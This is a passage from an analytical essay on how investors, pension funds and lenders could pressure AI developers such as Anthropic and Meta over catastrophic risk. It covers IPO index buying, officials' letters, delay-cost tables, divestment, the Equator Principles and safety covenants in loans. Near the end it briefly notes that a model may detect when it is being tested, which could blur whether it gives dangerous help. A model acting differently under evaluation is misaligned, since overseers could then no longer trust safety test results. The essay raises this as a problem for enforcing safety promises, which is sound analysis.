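Amodei also points to decisions that required some sacrifice from the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by Mowshowitz, Anthropic delayed its Mythos model, restricted what its models will do in biology, refused to sell to companies based in China, and fell out with the US defence department over how the military could use Claude. These decisions are better evidence than a mission statement. But they are mostly limits on who may use the models and for what, and a company could keep them all while developing more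 powerful systems as fast as it can.

This is the critics' main complaint. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, said Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reported that he joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. The campaigner Max Tegmark accused the company of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic allowed to examine its internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

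Critics also object that Anthropic has loosened its rules. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published similar policies, which supports Amodei's theory that a leading company can set standards for the rest. But the third version no longer commits Anthropic to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risk is under control. If competitors copy that change too, the industry will become less cautious.

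Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that this is a reason not to let the industry regulate itself, especially when the company calling for restraint is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His objection holds even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic's founders can now ignore their shareholders, but they also decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough. The company they control owes its suppliers $900.9 billion.

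## Public pension funds that would own the shares through an index

Many of Anthropic's new shareholders will own its shares through index funds, without having decided to buy them. An index fund holds shares in every company on a published list, such as the Russell 3000 (roughly the 3,000 largest listed companies in the United States), in proportion to the value of each company's shares that the public can trade. When the index provider adds a company, the fund buys its shares, whatever the fund's manager thinks of the price or the danger. Public pension funds use index funds because they are cheap and most managers who pick shares fail to beat them.

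FTSE Russell and Nasdaq changed their rules in 2026 to admit very large new listings sooner, according to *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Wang, 2026). Anthropic could therefore join the Russell 1000, which consists of the largest companies in the Russell 3000, on 11 December, about three weeks after its first day of trading. It is due to enter the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December.

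The bank Berenberg expected index funds to buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month. Intropic estimated that their purchases would equal 29% of the shares sold in the IPO. Traders who know when the index funds will buy can buy first and sell to them at a higher price. Just over two weeks after the listing, the shares had already risen more than 45%, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026).

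### The officials' letters

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, oversees pension funds that pay benefits to more than 750,000 people, including teachers, police officers and firefighters. In October 2026, he asked Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Dario Amodei had called for prudence in developing AI, and Levine wanted him to be as prudent about when to hold the IPO.

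The city's funds held $330 billion at the end of August. Only about $7 million of that was exposed to Anthropic, all through private equity, CNA reported. But the city tracks the Russell 3000, so its funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the index, a spokesperson for Levine's office said, according to Daily Sabah.

As a rough estimate, the city would buy about $100 million of Anthropic's shares. This assumes that $50 billion of the city's money tracks the index, the whole US stock market is worth $60 trillion, and Anthropic trades at $120, about 45% above its offer price. The 980 million shares sold in the IPO would then be worth $118 billion, or 0.2% of the market. If the founders and early investors eventually sold all their shares too, the city's holding would grow to about $1.3 billion.

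Levine warned that a catastrophic safety failure after the listing could sharply reduce the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). That drop alone gives his own funds little reason to worry, because they would lose only 0.03% of their assets if the $100 million holding became worthless. They would lose far more from a failure that also damaged the rest of the economy.

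Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sent Amodei ten questions later that month and asked for answers by 3 November, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026). Her main objection was that index funds would have to buy the shares with people's retirement savings even if the price was volatile or too high. She also argued that so much new capital would speed up the technology while the public was still debating its safety. In the letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding*, she described public pensions as "already heavily exposed" to Anthropic, but New York City's exposure was only 0.002% of its assets.

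In November, six state financial officers objected that public shareholders would have too little voting power, because Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. They also asked for analyses of 6-, 12- and 24-month delays in new models. This request is more useful than one to pause the listing, because the analyses would help show whether Anthropic could afford to keep its promise to take as long as safety requires.

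Anthropic had contacted Levine by 16 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), but did not pause the listing. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that the nonprofit evaluator METR would have access to its systems similar to an employee's. Levine's letter is unlikely to have caused this, because Amodei had promised such access in September and the letter became public on the day of the announcement. On 18 November, the day before trading began, Warren complained that Anthropic had failed to answer for the risks to retirement savings and that regulators were "asleep at the switch", according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat to 'Entire Financial*.

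Paul Atkins, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called the warning of existential risk in Anthropic's filing "an unusual type of disclosure" and said his staff were reviewing the filing, according to Asianet Newsable's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Says SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI*. The review concerned what Anthropic told investors, so it gave the SEC no reason to ask whether the models were safe.

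Pension officials had tried a similar approach in May, when Levine and the heads of two other large public funds, which together managed more than $1 trillion, objected to the reported plan for Elon Musk's control of SpaceX after its listing. They called the structure the most favourable to management ever brought to US markets at that scale (New York City Comptroller, *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost Raise*, 2026). In June, Warren asked the SEC to delay the listing, partly because of the changes to index rules. SpaceX went public that month anyway and raised $75 billion.

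### A simple analysis of a delay

Anyone can make a rough version of the analysis that the six officers requested. The following example estimates how much cash Anthropic would need during a delay and how much of its value shareholders would lose. It assumes that:

- Revenue starts at $68 billion a year, four times the $17.0 billion that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026.
- If Anthropic waits alone, a fifth of its revenue moves to competitors each year and never comes back. If every company waits, revenue stays level.
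- Anthropic pays its suppliers $70.7 billion in the first year, as its prospectus says it must, and $103 billion in the second, the average annual cost of its largest computing deals once suppliers have delivered everything. Its other costs are $21 billion a year.
- All later profits arrive late by the length of the delay, and investors discount them at 10% a year.

A delay of T years multiplies the company's value by (1/1.1)^T. If the company waits alone, it also loses customers, which multiplies its value by a further 0.8^T.

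| Delay | Cash needed if Anthropic waits alone | Fall in value if it waits alone | Fall in value if every company waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $14 billion | 15% | 5% |
| 12 months | $31 billion | 27% | 9% |
| 24 months | $106 billion | 47% | 17% |

On these assumptions, the $107 billion that Anthropic raised in November would be just enough to pay for a two-year delay. Shareholders would lose much more than that, because a 27% fall in the value of a $1.5 trillion company is about $400 billion.

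The share of customers who leave matters most. If customers accounting for two-fifths of revenue left each year, instead of one-fifth, a 12-month delay would reduce Anthropic's value by 45%. Existing business customers spent about nine times as much in the latest quarter as a year earlier, according to Observer, and spending that grew so quickly might also shrink quickly. But the example ignores the money Anthropic could earn by using its training chips to serve customers, which would reduce the loss from a short delay.

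Anthropic could produce a much better version from its own data. It knows how many customers switched when a competitor released a stronger model, and which contracts let it postpone payments. Investors could then check whether a delay would cause it to breach the terms of its debt.

### An owner of the whole market

A large pension fund is a universal owner, an investor with so broad a share of the economy that it bears the harm its companies do to one another. If an AI system shut down banks and power stations, the fund would lose money on its shares in banks and power companies, even if the AI company did well. An analysis for Anthropic's shareholders would leave out those losses because it would count only Anthropic's own.

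Suppose a risky decision would raise Anthropic's value by 10%, but with a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that destroys Anthropic and wipes 10% off everything else. Someone who owned only Anthropic shares would approve, because a 10% gain far outweighs a one-in-1,000 chance of losing everything. The New York funds should want Anthropic to refuse, because they would gain $10 million on their Anthropic shares but lose an expected $33 million on their $330 billion.

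The argument is weaker for a delay across the whole industry, because a universal owner also owns the companies that would earn less. Suppose $15 billion of the New York funds' money is in companies that depend on AI as much as Anthropic does. The next table compares the funds' losses from a delay with the $33 billion they would lose in the same disaster. The disaster columns show how far the disaster's probability would have to fall to make up for the delay.

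| Delay | Loss if Anthropic waits alone | Fall in chance of disaster needed | Loss if every AI company waits | Fall in chance of disaster needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $15 million | 0.04 points | $0.7 billion | 2.1 points |
| 12 months | $27 million | 0.08 points | $1.4 billion | 4.1 points |
| 24 months | $47 million | 0.14 points | $2.6 billion | 7.9 points |

(Points are percentage points.)

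A delay by Anthropic alone would cost the funds very little. The cost would be even lower than the figure in the table, because some of Anthropic's customers would move to Google or Microsoft, which the funds also own. But this might hardly reduce the danger if rivals kept going. A delay by every company would probably reduce the danger more, but it would cost the funds nearly 50 times as much. Universal owners therefore have a strong financial reason to ask one company to be careful, and a weaker one to ask the whole industry to slow down.

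The second reason depends heavily on how bad the disaster would be. If it halved the value of everything the funds owned, a 12-month delay by every company would need to reduce the disaster's probability by only 0.8 percentage points to be worth its cost. The cost of the delay also depends on how much of AI's future profit is already in share prices, since the funds would lose little from postponing profits that prices didn't yet include.

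A universal owner also has a reason to let others press AI companies to be more careful. If New York persuades the companies, every other pension fund benefits without paying for the campaign. That incentive matters little when the campaign is a letter, which costs almost nothing, but it discourages a fund from giving up returns by itself.

### Whether members' survival is a financial interest

The universal-owner argument is stronger for disasters that people survive than for extinction. If everyone died, the New York funds would lose $330 billion of assets, but they would also have no pensions to pay. Most US public pension funds owe more in pensions than they hold in assets, so extinction would eliminate a deficit on their balance sheets.

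A pension fund exists for its members, however, and members lose their income when they die. If a retired teacher receives $40,000 a year and can expect to live another 20 years, an immediate 1% risk of death costs her $8,000 in expected payments. The fund's accounts would count that $8,000 as a saving.

Trustees have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to manage money in the interest of the people it belongs to. This duty probably doesn't cover members' survival. In a 2014 case about private pension plans, the US Supreme Court ruled that the "benefits" trustees must pursue are financial ones, such as retirement income. The federal law in that case doesn't apply to city and state funds, but many of them operate under similar rules. A trustee could argue that members must be alive to receive retirement income, but that argument would make every danger to their health, including cars, alcohol and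 air pollution, a matter for the investment committee.

The answer greatly changes how much a delay must reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. The table gives this reduction for a 12-month delay by every company, which costs the New York funds $1.4 billion.

| What trustees count | Loss from extinction | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assets minus pensions owed | None, if the fund has a deficit | No reduction is enough |
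| Assets alone | $330 billion | 0.4 points |
| 750,000 members' lives at $10 million each | $7.5 trillion | 0.02 points |

If the risk of extinction is 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the delay would have to remove about a twelfth of that risk if trustees count only assets, and less than a two-hundredth if they count members' lives. The third row values a life at $10 million, the figure US agencies use to judge safety rules. A government could therefore defend the calculation easily, but a pension trustee probably could not, because the law gives trustees a narrower job.

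Trustees don't need to settle this question to act on AI risk, because large disasters short of extinction would cause members ordinary financial harm. Cohen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argued in *State Officials’ Letter to Asset Managers* that fiduciary duty requires investors to consider material risks and long-term opportunities. The 17 officials who signed it were replying to a letter from a rival group of state officials, whose view they said would force asset managers to oversee companies passively. They pointed out that the 100 largest companies make up more than 70% of the US market, which makes many holdings "structurally inescapable". Investors who can't sell their shares in a company have more reason to try to influence it.

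The duty also requires a fund to spend its members' money sensibly. Trustees can easily defend a letter or a vote that costs almost nothing, even if it has little chance of success. They would need evidence that giving up $1 billion of returns would reduce the danger to defend doing so, and one fund acting alone would struggle to provide any.

### Letters, votes and changes of manager

Engagement, which means talking to a company and asking it to change, works best when the investor has something the company wants. Before an IPO, pension funds can refuse to order shares. But investors had ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, and index funds would have to buy soon after the IPO whatever their clients said. Levine's funds therefore had little to threaten Anthropic with except bad publicity.

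SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, appealed to the banks instead. In October, it urged Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, which were helping to sell the shares, to postpone the IPO, according to its *Artificial Intelligence*. The listing went ahead on schedule. The banks had a clear reason to ignore the request, because they earn fees from a completed sale.

Pension funds can also pressure the managers of their index accounts, who often vote the shares and talk to companies on the funds' behalf. In November 2025, Levine's predecessor, Brad Lander, recommended that the city's funds seek new bids for $42.3 billion managed by BlackRock. BlackRock had said it would not try to control companies through its discussions with executives, and Lander thought this made it too weak on climate change. BlackRock accused him of politicising pension funds, according to Newsmax's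 *NYC Comptroller's BlackRock Clash to Test Mamdani* (2025).

A fund can move its index account to another manager without selling its shares or giving up returns. The threat of lost fees gives the fund more leverage over the manager than a letter would give it over Anthropic. BlackRock owned more than 5% of about 2,800 US companies, so a change in how it votes could matter far more than New York's own votes. But Republican officials had withdrawn money from BlackRock for the opposite reason, and a manager with clients on both sides may prefer to say little about AI too.

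A shareholder can also ask a company to put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. These votes are usually advisory, though a board may find it embarrassing to ignore a large minority. On 30 November 2026, SOC Investment Group listed proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, asking each company to disclose how much revenue its AI products bring in and how much revenue it would need to earn a competitive return on its spending.

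These requests all concern business failure rather than extinction. Business failure is the risk trustees can most easily justify raising. The answers could still help someone worried about safety, because a company that needs its AI revenue to triple quickly will find it hard to delay a model.

The vote at Amazon will be the best measure of what ordinary investors think. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority at Alphabet, so they can defeat a proposal even if every other shareholder supports it. The same is true of Anthropic's founders if they vote together.

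Getting a proposal onto the ballot can also be difficult. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2020, a shareholder with $25,000 of stock must hold it for a year before filing, so a fund that bought Anthropic shares at the listing would have to wait until November 2027. From November 2025 to September 2026, the SEC's staff also did not give their view on most disputes over whether a company could leave a proposal off the ballot. During that period, companies could exclude a proposal without the staff's agreement, and a shareholder who objected had to go to court or use publicity.

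### Leaving the shares out

A pension fund that objects to Anthropic can ask its manager to track the Russell 3000 without the company's shares. Investors call this exclusion if they have not yet bought the shares, and divestment if they sell shares they already own. Leaving out Anthropic would pose little financial risk to the New York funds. If its share price doubled, they would miss a gain of $100 million, or 0.03% of their assets, and if it fell to zero, they would avoid a loss of the same size.

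The effect on Anthropic would be small too. New York's $100 million is about 0.5% of the $19 billion that Berenberg expected index funds to buy in the first month, and other investors would buy the shares at an only slightly lower price.

Excluding one company would also leave the fund heavily invested in the same project. Amazon, Google and Nvidia own shares in Anthropic and sell it chips or computing power. Evan LeFlore of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Common Dreams that a broad index fund already holds shares in Anthropic's suppliers. To avoid investing in frontier AI, a fund would have to exclude several of the largest companies in the market. Its returns could then differ greatly from the index's, which would be much harder for trustees to defend to their members.

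The campaign for divestment from fossil fuels is the closest precedent. It began on American university campuses in about 2011 and has since won pledges from institutions that manage roughly $40 trillion. That total counts everything the institutions own, so it is a poor measure of how many shares they sold. The campaign worried some companies, including Shell, which warned its shareholders in 2018 that divestment could hurt its share price and its ability to raise money. Yet the world used more oil in 2024 than when the campaign began, and oil companies could still pay for new wells with the money from their sales.

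In 2021, three of New York City's pension funds voted to sell about $4 billion of fossil-fuel holdings. Some members sued, arguing that the trustees had put politics ahead of pensions. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 because the city must pay members' pensions in full regardless of how the funds perform, so the members had not lost anything. By the same reasoning, members who feared extinction would probably struggle to sue trustees for doing too little about AI.

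AI companies may be more vulnerable to such a campaign than oil companies, because they spend more than they earn and repeatedly need outside money. But the campaign would have to persuade the investors who supply that money, and they were competing for Anthropic's shares in November. Its best chance may be to make AI a more urgent political issue, as climate campaigners tried to do with fossil fuels, because governments can regulate companies even when they don't need new investors.

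Pension funds could also ask index providers to change their rules. After the social media company Snap sold shares without votes in 2017, S&P barred new companies with several classes of shares from its main US indices, a rule it kept until 2023. An index provider could require ordinary shareholders to have a majority of votes, or restore a one-year waiting period. Either rule would free every fund that tracks the index from having to buy the shares immediately, and no trustee would have to explain why returns differed from the benchmark. Either rule would affect a founder's plans only if index money mattered enough to the share price, and the S&P rule did not stop companies from listing with unequal votes.

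Pension funds have more control when they invest outside an index. New York's original $7 million reached Anthropic through private equity managers that the city chose and whose contracts it could negotiate. A fund that invests new money this way can ask for safety conditions before it commits, while the company still needs the cash.

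## Lending and responsible-investment standards applied to an AI data centre

Banks often attach conditions to new financing for dams, mines and power stations, and they have written standards for doing so. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is a good test of whether those standards work for AI, because it is very large and much of its funding is borrowed.

Meta announced Hyperion in December 2024 as a $10 billion project. By July 2026 it planned to spend $50 billion on 5 gigawatts of computing capacity across more than 3,200 acres of former farmland, according to WWNO's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026). The asset manager Blue Owl owns 80% of the original project and Meta owns 20%, according to Fortune (2025). Beignet Investor, the company through which Blue Owl's funds invest, sold $27.3 billion of bonds to pay for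 a campus of about 2 gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. Meta rents the campus, and the bondholders depend on its rent. At the 6.58% yield Fortune gives, interest comes to about $1.8 billion a year.

### Which loans the Equator Principles cover

The Equator Principles (2020) are ten voluntary rules for banks that finance large projects. Members promise not to lend to a project that doesn't comply. The rules mainly cover two kinds of loan:

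- **Project finance**, which the borrower repays from the project's own income, if the project costs at least $10 million.
- **Corporate loans** of at least $50 million for two years or more, if most of the money goes to one project that the borrower controls.

Hyperion's $27.3 billion of debt falls outside the Principles because it consists of bonds. *The Equator Principles Implementation Note* (Equator Principles Association, 2020) excludes project bonds, even if the bank selling them also lends to the same project. It also excludes short-term loans that a bond will later repay. Companies can also avoid review under the Principles by combining projects in one loan. In one of the note's examples, a $1.8 billion loan for three separate $600 million factories is exempt because no factory receives more than half the money. By the same rule, a technology company could borrow $60 billion for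 three unrelated $20 billion data centres without review.

The Equator Principles have 126 members, according to the organisation's *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*, and its office doesn't verify what they report. JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had all left by March 2024, though they said the Principles would continue to inform their work (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024). According to Devex, the banks left after changes to the organisation's governance and membership rules, while Republicans were pressing US banks over such commitments.

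Their absence matters for AI. *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026), from the Alliance for Affordable Energy, reports that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were arranging a loan for 85% of the cost of another Louisiana data centre, which the developer Hut 8 is building for Anthropic. Unlike Hyperion's bonds, such a loan could come under the Principles, but only if a member bank lends the money. Members do finance data centres elsewhere. MUFG Bank, for example, lists one in Chile among the projects it reviewed in 2025.

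### What a review of Hyperion would examine

If member banks had lent the $27.3 billion instead, they would first have put the project in one of three categories, based on the severity of its possible effects. Category A projects could do serious harm that is "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented". Category B projects have limited and mostly reversible effects, and category C projects have little or no effect. Standard Chartered put 13 of its 70 project loans from 2025 in category A, 41 in B and 16 in C.

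Hyperion would almost certainly be in category A. In May 2026, the Equator Principles (2026) issued guidance on data centres that lists undeveloped land, new fossil-fuel power plants and a large workforce among the typical signs of a category A project. Hyperion has all three, with about 7,500 construction workers expected at the site.

The table shows the main steps that would follow. The last column is hypothetical, since the Principles don't require any of it.

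| Step | At the data centre | The same step for the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The borrower studies the effects on land, water, climate, workers and neighbours | The developer studies what its models could do if safeguards failed |
| Consultation | Local people hear about the risks and can complain | People everywhere, or their governments, have a say |
| Independent review | An outside consultant checks the assessment | Outside evaluators test the models |
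| Covenants | The borrower promises to carry out its plan for reducing harm | The developer promises to keep to its safety rules |
| Monitoring | Outside experts check compliance until the loan is repaid | Evaluators test each new model |

The review would have several local effects to examine. WWNO reported that crashes on the roads leading to Hyperion have risen by more than 600% and that a nearby primary school has closed its playground. Stan (2026) described evictions as well as bonuses for teachers in *Meta's Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town*. DiLaura and Meyerkopf (2026) estimate in *Enforceable guarantees or pinky promises?* that the expanded campus and its power plants could use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. They work for a group that opposes the power plants, so a lender would want its own consultant to check the estimate.

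The banks would also have to look beyond the site, because the Principles cover "associated facilities", which the project needs in order to work and which nobody would build without it. Hyperion's gas plants fit that description, although the utility company Entergy is building them. Louisiana's regulators have approved three plants, and Entergy wants seven more. The regulators were due to vote on those seven in December, according to *‘LaPolitics’: Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?* (Alford and Jacobs, 2026).

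The dispute over these plants is partly about who would pay for them if Meta left. The Alliance for Affordable Energy says Meta could end its lease as early as 2033, before its 15-year power contract runs out. Entergy expects its other customers to gain $2.65 billion over 20 years, but an expert for the project's opponents calculated that a 3.5% error in Entergy's assumptions would eliminate the gain, according to Biz New Orleans' *Meta Plan for 7 More Power Plants Draws Scrutiny*. A lender could test both claims before construction, when changing the plan is still cheap.

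The review can leave out even some physical effects when a tenant runs the machines. Gas plants supplying 2 gigawatts around the clock would emit roughly 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The Principles require a study of cleaner alternatives when a project emits more than 100,000 tonnes a year. But under some leases, emissions from the tenant's electricity count as the tenant's, and the borrower doesn't have to include them.

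### Whether the review reaches the models

Neither the ten principles nor the guidance's chapter on risks mentions catastrophic or existential risk. The closest passage, a short one headed "Use of Data", covers privacy, freedom of expression and government interception. It says that data centre operators usually don't control what their customers do, and it leaves the "intended purpose of the data centre" to each bank's own list of things it won't finance.

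The guidance also includes a hypothetical 1-gigawatt campus that the borrower leases to a technology company. It identifies the borrower's limited control over operations as a risk, but its recommendations cover water, neighbours, power plants and the borrower's ability to manage such effects. A bank could follow all of them without asking what AI models the tenant planned to train.

A bank that wanted to cover extinction risk could find some basis for doing so in the text. Extinction would certainly be irreversible and unprecedented. A frontier model might also count as an associated facility, since a data centre built for AI has little use without one, but a model isn't a facility in the ordinary sense. The definition of "Affected Communities" is harder to apply because it covers only communities near the project, such as people in Richland Parish who might complain about noise from the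 cooling fans. People in other countries would have no say, even about a model that might kill them.

A bank may also apply extra standards at its own discretion, so it could demand safety tests of models without waiting for changes to the Equator Principles. But it would have to act alone, because under guidance on the Principles' website, members should not propose a collective boycott of any client, industry or project, for competition law reasons. If one bank demanded a safety test, Meta could borrow from another. AI companies face a similar problem when they fear that a rival will launch if they wait.

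The website also tells members to assume that any project can comply, given enough willingness and time. That assumption is reasonable for a noisy building, but it may be false for an AI system that nobody knows how to make safe. The Principles, like the US rules on pathogen research, set no maximum probability of disaster.

### What responsible investors ask about AI

Standards for investors are broader but much less specific. The UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment, launched in 2006, have about 5,000 signatories. Signatories commit to considering environmental, social and governance issues, using their influence as owners and reporting what they do. The six principles don't mention any particular technology or danger, including catastrophic or existential risk. A Hyperion bondholder could comply with them either by treating extinction as a social issue or by asking only about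 gas plants.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has published expectations about AI. Two of its executives, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, warn of "severe and uncharted risks" to companies and the people they affect. *Norges Bank Articulates Responsible AI Expectations* (Morrison, 2023) lists the expectations under three headings: board accountability, transparency and explainability, and risk management. None of these headings refers to catastrophic or existential risk, but a shareholder could use the risk management expectations to ask Meta's directors how they would handle a dangerous model.

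The Australian fund manager Alphinity and the national science agency CSIRO wrote *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024) to help investors compare companies. According to CSIRO, investors using the framework first look up the risks of 27 uses of AI in nine sectors, then judge a company's governance by ten indicators. The agency says the framework builds on existing concerns such as climate change, modern slavery and governance, but does not name extinction among them. Sorting risks by use works better for a bank that uses AI to approve mortgages than for a developer whose models serve every sector.

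### Turning a safety framework into a loan condition

AI companies' own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, address the danger much more directly, because they tie safeguards to what a model can do. In the first version of its framework, published in February 2025, Meta said it would not release a model that gave significant help with certain catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks until it had reduced the risk. It said it would stop development if a model would uniquely enable such an attack. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards before release at its "High" level and during development at its "Critical" level. The framework mainly covered harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far short of extinction.

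A company can usually change its framework whenever it likes. A lender could make the framework's promises harder to break by writing them into the loan contract as covenants. Banks already do this with environmental plans under the Equator Principles. If the borrower breaks a covenant and doesn't fix the problem within an agreed period, the bank may declare a default. Unlike a lawsuit or an insurance claim, a covenant can take effect before anyone is hurt.

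The contract could include a copy of the framework as of the day of signing. Loan contracts often treat accounting rules this way, so that later rule changes don't affect whether the borrower passes a financial test. With such a clause, Anthropic could still have dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally, but its lenders could have held it to the old version. A fixed copy might miss new dangers, so the contract should allow revised versions that an outside evaluator considers at least as strict.

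At Hyperion, the promise would have to appear in several contracts. The bondholders lend to Beignet Investor, whose joint venture with Meta is the landlord, but only Meta trains the models, so the lease would have to bind Meta as well. But Meta could still train its riskiest model in another building. A covenant in a loan to the developer would prevent this if it covered all of the developer's models, wherever it trains them.

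Staged payments on a construction loan end before the chips have trained anything, so the lender has nothing left to withhold when a dangerous model appears. Staging works better for a campus that keeps growing. Lenders could make funding for Hyperion's expansion from 2 to 5 gigawatts depend on how Meta had tested the models it trained in the first phase. Shareholders in a private funding round could also stage their money, as biotechnology investors often do by releasing it only as a drug passes its trials, but buyers of listed shares have only a vote.

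No financing for OpenAI, Anthropic or Hyperion is publicly known to depend on passing a safety test, though private contracts could contain such a condition. The known conditions, such as those on Amazon's investment in Anthropic, are commercial.

### Why lenders might not enforce the condition

Lenders have several ways to punish a developer that breaks a promise, but the harshest could hurt the lenders as much as the developer. The table shows how four of these penalties would apply to a loan the size of Hyperion's bond issue.

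| Penalty | Effect on the project | Effect on the lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Raise interest by half a percentage point | Costs $137 million a year more | They earn more from the breach |
| Block payments to the owners | Blue Owl and Meta receive no profits from it | They still get their interest |
| Withhold the next stage | Expansion stops | They may be left with a half-finished building |
| Declare a default and end the lease | Meta loses the campus | They lose the tenant who repays them |

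The lenders' most believable threat is to block payments to the owners, because they give up nothing by doing so. But Blue Owl, which trains no models, would bear 80% of the loss. The lease could require Meta to compensate Blue Owl for this loss if Meta breaks its promise.

A breach of the developer's promise would also be harder to prove in court than a missed payment, because experts may disagree about whether a model gives "significant" help to a terrorist, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. A developer that loses money whenever it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look hard. The contract should therefore penalise the developer for skipping a test or releasing a model without safeguards, not for finding the ability.

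The bigger obstacle to enforcing a safety covenant is that lenders want their money back. If a developer breaches the covenant but pays its interest on time, enforcement may only put the loan at risk. A government that guaranteed the debt would have more reason to enforce the covenant, since it is also responsible for the people in danger. Bondholders would find it harder to act than a single bank, because bond contracts usually require a substantial share of them to agree before they can demand early repayment.

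A strong borrower can also refinance a strict lender's loan with money from less strict investors. Hyperion's bonds were rated A+, and BlackRock alone bought more than $3 billion of them. Bank regulators could prevent some of this by requiring the same safety covenant in every large AI loan, and banks would then not have to organise a boycott. But much of the money for data centres now comes from bond investors and private credit funds, and bank regulators have little authority over either.
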